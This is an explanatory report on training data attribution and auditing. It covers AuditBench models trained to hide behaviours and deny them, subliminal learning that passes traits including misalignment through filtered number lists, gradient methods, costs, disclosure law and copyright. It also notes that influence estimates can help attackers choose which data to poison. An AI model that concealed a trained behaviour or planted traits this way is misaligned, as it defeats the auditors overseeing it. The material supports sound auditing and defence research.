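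Auditors may sometimes recover training text that reveals a hidden behaviour from the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents that described it, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. An AI agent then investigated each model without access to the training data. The most successful tool had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to complete. The agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% using ordinary chat. Its success rate with the tool was above 80% on models trained on documents, but the improvement was modest on models trained on conversations.

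One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs. These methods work because the training text mentions the behaviour or the situation that triggers it.

### Learning to love owls from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. The experiment has four steps:

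1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number lists per dataset. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under Qwen's standard opening instruction, and it reached 97.9% under a different one. Code and written reasoning can also transmit traits, including misalignment.

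Stricter filtering wouldn't obviously help, because the lists never mention the animal. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the data, and gave a model many of the lists as examples in its prompt. Neither approach identified the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

### Why both models need the same starting point

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a version of the calculation.

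Suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀ and the teacher's parameters are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with each parameter. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about J(x)Δ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

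Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = |J(x)Δ|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from a different model, its J(x) differs from the teacher's and the overlap can be negative.

The calculation covers one small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. A teacher that is only instructed to love owls has the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero and the argument doesn't directly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.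 The vector's effect on the numbers is specific to each model, so a different model can't learn much from them.

The rule about starting points has exceptions. In some of Madl's experiments, language models passed on a preference for a named company or other entity to student models that didn't share their starting point. Madl excluded the name from the student's training objective, but the student's probability for the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because words whose output parameters are close to the name's carried the preference.

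Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is also an unstable way to transmit behaviour. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small added set, and the 50.4% result for wolves fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction used in training. But Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, so it isn't limited to small open models.

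### Looking for the responsible tokens

An early explanation was that some number tokens are entangled with animal names, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later showed that students still learned the trait from data without entangled tokens. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the tokens at the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Masking these tokens during training mostly removed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

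Removal can therefore work, but this method requires the teacher and teachers with other traits for comparison, and an auditor with only a file of numbers has neither. The method finds the tokens by checking how the text would have differed under another teacher, so it doesn't rely on resemblance.

Even a successful search may not lead to particular examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a biased teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. In one run, the new lists preserved 92% of the transfer. No single list mattered there, because the trait was carried by how often each number appeared across the whole dataset. This is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, cited by Hadley and Gultepe, in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. The signal may take different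 forms in different models.

Another approach is to stop the teacher from writing the telltale characters. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested this on two models, 16 traits and six formats, such as numbers and punctuation. They banned the character that most distinguished the biased teacher from a neutral one, and a new telltale character appeared in 102 of the 192 combinations. When they banned all digits, a teacher biased toward snails wrote "snail" instead, and when they banned the word, it wrote fragments such as "snai".

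However, the student didn't learn everything that remained. Under the widest ban, the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher still differed 81% as much as before, but the transfer fell to a quarter of its earlier level. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by altering the small part of the teacher's network that wrote the trait into its output. An auditor who checks only the text could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

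Diluting the data can work better than searching it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in one experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, the effect almost disappeared when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But in that paper's own experiments, adding clean data strengthened a trait that appears only after a trigger. The poisoned examples taught the student little by themselves, so scoring each example separately would miss the combined effect.

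### What gradients can detect

Gradient-based attribution should have an advantage here because it doesn't require the data to resemble the behaviour. A list of numbers can have a gradient that overlaps with the gradient for "my favourite animal is the owl", even though the two texts share no words or subject matter.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small student network learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on that task, only by copying some extra outputs of a teacher network that could recognise them. The student reached 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for digit recognition and for copying had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of training steps, and the small effects added up. If the signal is spread as thinly in a language model,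 a ranking of individual examples would probably be mostly noise.

Hadley and Gultepe therefore averaged gradients over whole datasets. They gave some teacher models a preference for an animal by adding a steering vector, and others by instruction. For Gemma 2B with steered teachers, the average gradient of each number dataset pointed slightly towards the correct animal's vector. The match was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and there was no useful signal in either model for instructed teachers. The original model's activations on the data revealed nothing in any of these cases, which suggests that activation-based scores that need little compute, like Goodfire's, would also work poorly.

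This is some way from a usable audit. Hadley and Gultepe already had the vectors for the possible animals, and they say they probably couldn't have identified the traits without those vectors. They also didn't test whether removing the data with the strongest signal would prevent the traits from transferring.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, followed the effect through the whole training run. Let dₜ be the change that the biased data makes to the gradient at step t, and let λₜ measure how much a small change in that gradient would alter the final behaviour. The total effect is approximately

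the sum of λₜ · dₜ over all training steps.

As in MAGIC, λₜ is calculated backwards from the finished model, so it depends on all the training after step t. This later training can change the direction of the earlier data's effect. Xu trained a small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls, then continued training it on other data. In 42 ordinary continuations, the earlier numbers made the model favour owls more in 29 cases and less in 13. The method correctly predicted the direction in all 42.

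Part of the effect was stored in the optimiser's running average of past gradients. When Xu copied only this average into a model trained on neutral numbers, nothing changed at first, but the model's parameters began to differ as training continued. An auditor who examines only the parameters saved after training on a suspicious dataset could therefore miss part of its effect. The runs were short, the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the study traced the effect of the biased data as a whole rather than ranking the lists.

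Good attribution scores might still not help fix a model. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of data removal on several broad behaviours that a model had picked up in fine-tuning. Removing the examples that attribution methods ranked highest was generally no better than removing random ones. Removal did work for emergent misalignment, where the researchers knew which data was bad. Many of the behaviours still appeared when the researchers trained on only a narrow slice of the data, so there may have been no small set of examples to remove.

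### Finding the trait instead of the examples

An auditor may not need to know which lists of numbers caused the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) treats the numbers as evidence of the instruction the teacher model received. Its method, SALVE, searches for a readable prompt that accounts for the data, and in the standard experiment it reliably found prompts that named the trait. An auditor can use a model to recover a trait that people can't see in the numbers.

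In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the student's parameters. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks. The researchers fine-tune a separate student on each dataset and compare how the students' parameters changed. The trait should change every student by about the same amount, while the changes from learning each task's skills should vary.

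Suppose three students move by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.90 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 8 and 5 along the direction of some skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill stands out. The variances are 0.005 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the trait now stands out instead.

The full method does this for all directions at once by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered animal preferences that were not specified in advance, and removing the direction it found suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. But it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and it would miss a trait that affects each student differently.

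Records of which model wrote each example would also help, because an auditor could then remove all the data from a suspect teacher without having to find the signal in it. The largest reduction in OLMo 2's harmful compliance came from a similar step, removing every pair that included an answer from any of four source models.

### Why copying is easier to search for

A copyright claimant always has a work to compare with the output, and she can search for it in the training data if she gets access. An auditor who wants to know why a model shows a preference for owls has nothing comparable to search for when the training data is a file of numbers.

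If training on a writer's book affects an output that doesn't resemble the book, the writer has no claim over that output under US law. A safety auditor can't ignore such influence, because a model that became misaligned by training on a list of numbers is as dangerous as one that became misaligned by training on violent text.

Training on another model's output could still make a claimant's search harder. Suppose one developer trains a model on a novel, and a second developer trains a new model on the first model's output. The novel might not appear in the second dataset. If the new model produced a close imitation, the novelist could compare it with her book, but to show that the likeness came from copying, she would probably need the first model's training records as well.

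## Cost and access: who can run an attribution audit

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus with a gradient-based method takes nearly as much computation as training on it again, and usually only the developer has the necessary files.

### What a trillion tokens would cost

Most of the cost comes from computing a gradient for every training example and storing the results. Approximating the Hessian is a third expense. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) measured the first two for its method, LoGra. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, LoGra processed 4,696 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take about 59,000 processor-hours, or two and a half days on 1,000 processors. At the paper's estimate of about $4 an hour for an A100, that would cost about $240,000. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so scoring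 all of them would cost about $3.5 million.

Storage is the harder problem. An uncompressed gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. If an auditor cut the trillion tokens into 500-token passages, the gradients of all 2 billion passages would fill 32 million terabytes. LoGra's compressed gradients took 3.5 terabytes for a billion tokens, so they would take 3,500 terabytes for a trillion. At the quoted $0.03 per terabyte per hour, storing them for a year would cost about $920,000, nearly four times as much as computing them.

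The alternative is to recompute the gradients for every batch of queries, as EK-FAC does. Choe and colleagues estimate that this would take 11,300 processor-hours, or about $45,000, for 256 queries over a billion tokens. At the speed they measured, the same job would take under two hours with LoGra's stored gradients. Over a trillion tokens, each LoGra query would still take about seven processor-hours and cost $28, though larger batches would probably lower this. As with MAGIC, this cost is a bigger problem for royalties than for safety audits, because royalties require a separate query for every track.

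### How LoGra compresses a gradient

In a linear layer, each token adds the product of an error signal g and an input a to the gradient. Ordinary random projection, as in TRAK, starts from the full gradient, and for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 compressed numbers, its random matrix alone would take 128 terabytes. LoGra shrinks the two lists before multiplying them, which gives the same result as compressing the full gradient from both sides:

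(Pₒg)(Pᵢa)ᵀ = Pₒ(gaᵀ)Pᵢᵀ.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a gradient with 16.8 million entries. LoGra reduces the input and output dimensions to 64 each, so it stores 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Its projection matrices take about 1 GB in total.

In small tests with retraining, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain gradient products. For the large models, Choe and colleagues could only check the results by reading the top-ranked texts. LoGra matched Llama 3's answer about a dream-manipulation product with an article on inducing lucid dreams. Results were worse for the smaller Pythia-1.4B, whose answer about household robots was matched with a news report on a criminal sentencing.

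### Smaller stores

A larger projection makes the scores more accurate but takes more disk space, and the Hessian approximation grows with the square of the projection's size. Even in GPT-2 small, one layer's approximation can exceed 80 GB. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks both the approximation and the stored gradients. It keeps only the Hessian's most important directions and replaces each compressed gradient with the product of a few columns and rows, often one of each. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this gradient format to trace a loss of safety to training data, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

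One column and one row are a crude summary. In OLMo 3 7B, they capture only 31–39% of a gradient's squared size. But the space they save allows a larger projection, which more than makes up for the loss in some settings. These are results for GPT-2 small, with 487 queries and disk space in gibibytes (slightly larger than gigabytes):

| Method | LDS | Disk space | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
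| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large store | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, large store | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small store | 0.139 | 4.1 | 3 seconds |
| LoGra, small store | 0.137 | 36 | 16 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) go further and keep only the sign of each compressed number, plus one scale per layer. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 KB per example and gave results competitive with those of methods that used over 100 times as much. At that size, the gradients for the trillion tokens would take up about 32 terabytes. However, they checked the method against retraining only on GPT-2. On the OLMo 2 models, they measured how well it reproduced uncompressed influence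 scores.

### Two libraries from 2026

Bergson (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source library built mostly at EleutherAI. It can store gradients for later queries, or score each training example as it processes the data and keep only the scores. The second option needs very little disk space, but the auditor has to choose the queries in advance. A developer can also avoid a separate pass later by recording gradients during training, which increases running time by an estimated 17%.

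The Bergson library makes it easier to compare methods on equal terms. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times and found an LDS of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise auditors to use the method closest to MAGIC that their budget allows. On one machine with eight A100s, Bergson could handle models of up to 72 billion parameters with plain gradient products and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

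*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves time without further approximation. The library can store a gradient as separate inputs and error signals or multiply them into the full gradient, and it uses the more efficient form for each layer and operation. For a 500-token passage in the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the separate form takes 4.1 million numbers and the full gradient takes 16.8 million. Above 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. On average, dattri-LLM ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

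With EK-FAC and compressed gradients, it processed 84 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, on a 7-billion-parameter model. It used four H200s, which are newer and faster than A100s. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 26,000 processor-hours. The same number of tokens would take about 390,000 processor-hours on a 110-billion-parameter model. These are long extrapolations, because each timing run scored only 512 passages.

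### The largest runs, and what they left out

A speed test on 512 passages is not an audit. These are the largest runs of each method, among the studies discussed here, that scored a substantial dataset:

| Method | Parameters | Data scored |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | A fraction of the pretraining text |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of pretraining text |
| LoGra and LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
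| MAGIC | 7 billion, with LoRA | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text |

SOURCE's original tests used models of up to 120 million parameters, and Sony's unlearning study covered 115,000 tracks. The MAGIC run traced a model's knowledge of biology that could help someone make weapons to its training data. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random deletion. MAGIC can therefore work on a model of useful size, at least for a short fine-tuning run.

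Only Chang and colleagues scored the whole pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters, and their corpus was about 1% the size of Llama 3's. In the LoRIF experiments, Li and colleagues scored only fine-tuning data, except in their tests on GPT-2 small. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they cut each example to 512 tokens, so any text past that point in a long conversation received no score.

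In their Llama 3 experiment, Choe and colleagues took a random sample of a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. That is one token for every 15,000 in Llama 3's training data, and they only assumed that most of OpenWebText was in that data. A royalty based on such a sample would depend mostly on luck, since a song that occurs once would almost never be in it. Sampling is less of a problem for a safety auditor if thousands of examples cause the bad behaviour, because some of them will turn up in the sample. If only a handful of poisoned documents cause it, the sample will probably include none of them.

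Some researchers first search the corpus for texts that share words with the query and compute gradients only for those. This takes much less computation but, like text search, misses influential documents that are worded differently from the query.

### What outsiders lack

An outside auditor may lack any of four things:

- The model's parameters, without which nobody can compute its gradients or activations, or make it unlearn an output.
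- The training data, without which there is nothing to score.
- Checkpoints saved during training, which SOURCE and TracIn use.
- The order of the data and the exact training settings, which MAGIC needs to replay the run.

Publishing a model's parameters provides only the first item on the list. As Quirke and colleagues point out, the developers of Llama and Qwen release only final checkpoints, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning runs. Users of a closed music service such as Suno can get only its outputs.

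The companies that train the models have all four, but they have published little about using attribution on their commercial products. Grosse and colleagues worked mainly at Anthropic and Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and both groups computed scores on models that had only been pretrained. Neither study shows that a company runs such checks before a release. The clearest practical cases involve Ai2's open models. Ai2 removed misleading dates from its fine-tuning data after a text search, and Goodfire traced a fault in OLMo 2 with a probe that cost about $30 to run over the preference data.

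### Training a substitute model

An auditor who has the data but not the model can train a substitute, called a proxy, and compute scores on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this with TRAK. They trained different proxies on the target model's data, then measured how well the proxies' scores predicted the outputs of retrained copies of the target:

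| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Six-layer Music Transformer | Same design | 1 | 0.46 |
| | Three layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | Nine layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
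| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | Tiny GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it has the same type of architecture as the target, even if its size differs. The table mostly supports this, but two rows don't fit well. ResNet-18 lost more than two thirds of the accuracy despite being similar to ResNet-9, and the nine-layer Music Transformer lost over a third just by being deeper. An outsider who has to guess the target model's details could guess wrong and have no way to notice.

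Being able to query the target model hardly helped. Some proxies were trained to imitate the target's outputs and did so successfully, but their attribution scores were no more accurate, since two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. A subscription to a music service therefore does little to help a claimant run an attribution audit.

An outsider auditing a private fine-tuned model could perhaps compute attribution scores on its public base model instead. Scores from the public version of GPT-2, before any fine-tuning, had an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. But this was one small model and one dataset, and both LDS values are low.

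The LDS also averages over retrained models, so it doesn't show whether a proxy explains the particular model a company released. In EleutherAI's experiments with bad advice, the most influential examples often differed from one model to another. A defendant could fairly object that scores from a proxy describe a different model from the one it released.

### What disclosure rules would provide

In the limited-access study, Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor has the full training data, which they justify partly by pointing to new transparency laws. None of the main rules and proposals requires developers to disclose that much.

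The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, they name the main public datasets and list the internet domains they took the most material from. They don't have to list individual works or hand over any files. An auditor could download a named public dataset and, if the model's parameters are also public, compute influence scores for that part of the data. But she wouldn't know which documents the developer had filtered out. She couldn't run any gradient method on a closed model, even with the summary.

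The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 calls for itemised lists of the copyrighted works that developers used. The resolution isn't binding, so developers don't have to produce them unless the EU passes a new law. A songwriter could check a list to see whether her song was in the data, and an auditor could use it to try to rebuild the dataset. The rebuilt dataset would probably contain different versions of the works and different numbers of duplicates, and the auditor would still need the model. A list also wouldn't include the labels that mark one answer as better than another, which Goodfire had to change in OLMo 2.

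California's AB 412, a bill introduced in 2025, is narrower. Its 2025 version would make developers document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and answer owners who ask about their own works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that compliance is impossible because copyright arises automatically and developers have no complete register to check their data against. This objection is strong against a duty to identify every copyrighted work, but much weaker against a duty to answer an owner who supplies a copy, since OLMoTrace can search trillions of tokens for exact matches in seconds. Altered copies would be harder to find. The owner would still learn only whether the work was in the data, which isn't enough to run any of the attribution methods.

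To compute influence scores for a closed model, a claimant would need either a court order for access to the parameters and training data, or a developer willing to give an independent auditor that access. Stim avoids this problem by requiring attribution in its licence.

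## The same methods on both jobs: how far results agree

Few studies run the same attribution methods on more than one job, and none seems to include a copyright claim. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tests methods on three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe training data, and tracing facts. Finding unsafe data is half of a safety audit. Tracing a fact is a little like tracing a song for a copyright claim, because both involve starting from one output and looking for its sources.

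### Three tasks and no overall winner

For the first task, each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples to prepare Llama 3.1 8B for a particular exam, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. For the safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and used 10 to 30 similar unsafe examples as the query. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request.

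For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues designed a test that a word search couldn't pass by matching names. They took statements with one of 20 answers and consistently replaced the answer in half of them, for example Italy with Canada. The fine-tuned model then gave some of these wrong answers to new questions, and the methods had to find the altered statements. They also ran an older test with unaltered facts. *DataDignity* takes a similar precaution against name matching by using decoy documents that cover the right topic but leave out the answer.

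These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The two safety columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 or less for a random one. The last two give the share of correct sources in the top 50:

| Method | Exam | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, refusals added | Altered facts | Unaltered facts |
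|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2 | – | – | – | – |
| BM25 word search | 59.5 | – | – | 0.313 | 0.866 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 0.257 |
| LESS (gradient-based) | 60.0 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 0.036 |
| WildGuard classifier | – | 0.827 | 0.817 | – | – |

RepSim, which compares the model's activations, came closest to being the best method on all three tests. But word search did far better on unaltered facts, and WildGuard did better when the data contained refusals. The two gradient methods did worse than the average random selection on all three tests, though often only slightly.

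The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. On Pythia-1B, LESS was slightly better than RepSim at finding unsafe examples when there were no refusals. The researchers could run EK-FAC influence functions only on models with about a billion parameters. On Llama 3.2 1B, EK-FAC had the best mean reciprocal rank for altered facts, but it scored 0.33 on unsafe examples with refusals added, compared with 0.60 for RepSim.

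The attribution methods ranked many refusals as unsafe because refusals contain the same kinds of request as the unsafe examples, with opposite answers. An auditor who deleted the top-ranked examples would remove some of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

### Finding bad data and fixing the model

A method that was good at finding unsafe examples was not always good at fixing the model. Jiao and colleagues took the data without refusals and, for each method, removed its 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. On Llama 3.1 8B, RepSim found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but 74% of the retrained model's answers to one set of harmful prompts were still fully harmful. The figure for LESS was 55%, although it ranked the data much less accurately. LESS had the lowest rate of fully harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

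These percentages are noisy. Without any removal, the rate on the same prompts was 60%, so removing the data RepSim selected apparently made the model more harmful, which is hard to believe. The figures suggest that the test sets had only 10 to 30 prompts, and the researchers report no comparison with random removals.

Retraining gave a similar result for facts. With unaltered facts, BM25 found 87% of the sources and LESS found 4%, but the retrained model stated 29% of the facts when LESS's top ten examples were removed, compared with 39% when BM25's were removed. With altered facts, RepSim and gradient similarity found the same share of the sources, but the model repeated the false answer 20% of the time when RepSim's choices were removed and 1% of the time when gradient similarity's were removed. Gradient methods therefore seem better at finding data that affects the model's behavior, for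 both facts and safety, even when they are worse at finding data that looks relevant.

The query mattered even more than the method. In the safety task, the queries came from the same collections as the hidden examples. When the query was instead Pythia-1B's own most harmful answers, LESS's score fell from 0.72 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random order. The other gradient methods did equally badly on both. This is a serious problem for claimants as well as auditors, because both start from what the model produced. EleutherAI's bad-advice study also started from the model's own answers, but it contrasted bad answers with better ones to the same question, which may be why it worked.

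### How often two methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth compared the rankings directly instead of their success at a task. They fine-tuned each of seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and altered facts. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 documents with 12 methods. Four methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use embeddings from separate models, and three use shared words.

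The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Correlations within each family were moderate, and only the two embedding methods produced clearly similar rankings.

They also measured pairwise agreement, the share of document pairs that two methods rank in the same order. For example, if one method ranks four songs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on every pair except A and B, which is five of six pairs, or 83%. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs on average. If two methods agree on a share p of all pairs, the Kendall rank correlation between them is 2p − 1, so 75% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and 65% to 0.3.

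Only methods from the same family consistently agreed on more than 75% of pairs. Across families, only word-based and embedding methods agreed on more than 65%. Even two closely related methods, an influence function and a gradient method that adjusts for the optimiser, agreed on just 56% of pairs for general instructions, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The measure can give a high score to two methods that rank songs in opposite orders. For each query, the researchers fitted a rule with a single weight to some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The weight can be negative, so the rule either follows the first method's order or reverses it. If the second method ranked the songs D, C, B, A, the two methods would disagree about every pair, but the rule would predict all six correctly.

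This could explain why plain gradient scores and influence functions predicted each other's pairwise choices well although their rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on individual comparisons while disagreeing overall. But they drew the pairs at random from all the documents, so it seems more likely that the two rankings matched for some queries and were reversed for others. An auditor can correct a reversed ranking once she notices it, but in a songwriter's copyright dispute, it would present a song that helped to produce a track as one that made the track less likely.

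The disagreements were similar across models and datasets, so they probably reflect differences in what the methods measure. Schoenegger and Roth read the documents that four of the methods scored as most similar. BM25 had often matched documents that shared only a prompt template. The other three sometimes grouped refusals of dangerous requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, perhaps because both are standard replies.

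### Choosing a method to suit a claim

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use such findings to pick the method that supports a claim about influence after other methods had failed to.

A plaintiff's expert could, with little effort, find a method that ranks a song as influential even if it wasn't. Suppose a song had no influence on a track, and each method has a 5% chance of ranking it in the top 5%. An expert who tries four unrelated methods has a 19% chance that at least one does so, and with 12 the chance is 46%. These chances would be lower if the methods were related, but the expert can also vary the query, the damping or the checkpoint. A defendant's expert can do the same to find a method that scores the song near zero.

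The choice of attribution method in a licence has financial consequences. The manipulation that Keating and colleagues tested cost authors far more under TRAK than under LoGra, so a company planning to use that manipulation would want the licence to specify TRAK.

A deletion test may not settle a dispute between two experts. In the music experiments by Han and colleagues, TRAK and the plain gradient product both passed the deletion tests at every level, even though they divided influence between the whole model and individual outputs very differently. Opposing sides in a lawsuit could therefore present methods that had both passed but favoured different recordings.

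An expert witness can guard against this by fixing the method, query and settings before computing any scores. She should also disclose every method she tried and report how often the chosen method is wrong in tests where the answer is known. The other side's expert needs enough access to repeat the calculation, but often lacks it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how Meta's withholding of training data shaped the evidence in *Kadrey*.

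*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes shifting the burden of proof to the developer once a claimant has made an initial case. The developer would have to show that its training decisions did not contribute substantially to memorisation, and the claimant could then look for gaps in that analysis. This would reveal more details of the training, but it would also let the developer choose the first method of analysis.

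Experts who have only the finished model could at least agree on a standard measure. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) propose training the finished model further and averaging the results, and they show that existing gradient methods all approximate this in different ways. However, this measures how sensitive the finished model is to a work, not what the model would have been without it.

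*Who Owns the Output?* (2025) is more optimistic that attribution can provide forensic evidence for or against infringement. Its example is a hidden watermark in a training image that reappears in the model's output. The watermark would be strong evidence that the image was used, but it can be found in the output without an influence score. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) more cautiously recommends connecting technical tests to records of a known work and date, without relying on any one score above the rest.

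Disagreement between methods matters less to a safety auditor, because she can try several rankings and compare them by retraining. Goodfire ranked OLMo 2's preference data in three ways, and retraining showed which ranking removed most of the fault. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop at the first method that finds nothing. Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor should run a classifier as well as attribution methods, and judge each by retraining and testing on prompts held out of the search.

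### What each job requires

Proving infringement and dividing royalties make different demands on attribution, so this table separates them:

| | Infringement claim | Royalties | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of attribution | One work, including all its copies | A song or a catalogue | Words, examples or whole data sources |
| Query | One or a few outputs | Every output that earns money | Many instances of one behaviour |
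| Resemblance or effect | Resemblance, plus access to the work | Effect, if the licence pays for influence | Effect |
| Tolerance for error | Low, since one error can decide the case | Low for each payment, higher for totals | Fairly high, since a wrong deletion costs little data |
| How to check a result | Compare the works, or run an extraction test | Leave out a catalogue and retrain | Delete or change the data and retrain |
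| Who gains from distorting it | Either party | The AI company, a rights holder, or an attribution provider with songs of its own | A developer that wants to release the model |
| Results so far | GEMA won most of its case with simple prompts | STIM's pilot has published no accuracy figures | Removal cut OLMo 2's harmful answers by 63%, but cut misalignment from bad career advice only from 45% to 40% |

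Searching the data also helped reveal the hidden goal in the auditing game, but nobody has shown how to pick out the number lists that pass on a hidden trait.

The suitable method depends on the unit of attribution. Coalson and colleagues got better results by scoring single tokens than by scoring whole documents. A royalty system, however, must add up the scores of all the passages in a book, and any small bias that the passages share adds up too.

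Influence estimates can also help an outside attacker decide which training examples to alter to plant a chosen behaviour in a model.

### Do both jobs ask the same question?

Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that a tool that efficiently and accurately predicts how a model would behave if some of its training data had been left out could support royalties, external audits and AI safety research. They consider safety research the most promising of these uses for reducing large-scale risks.

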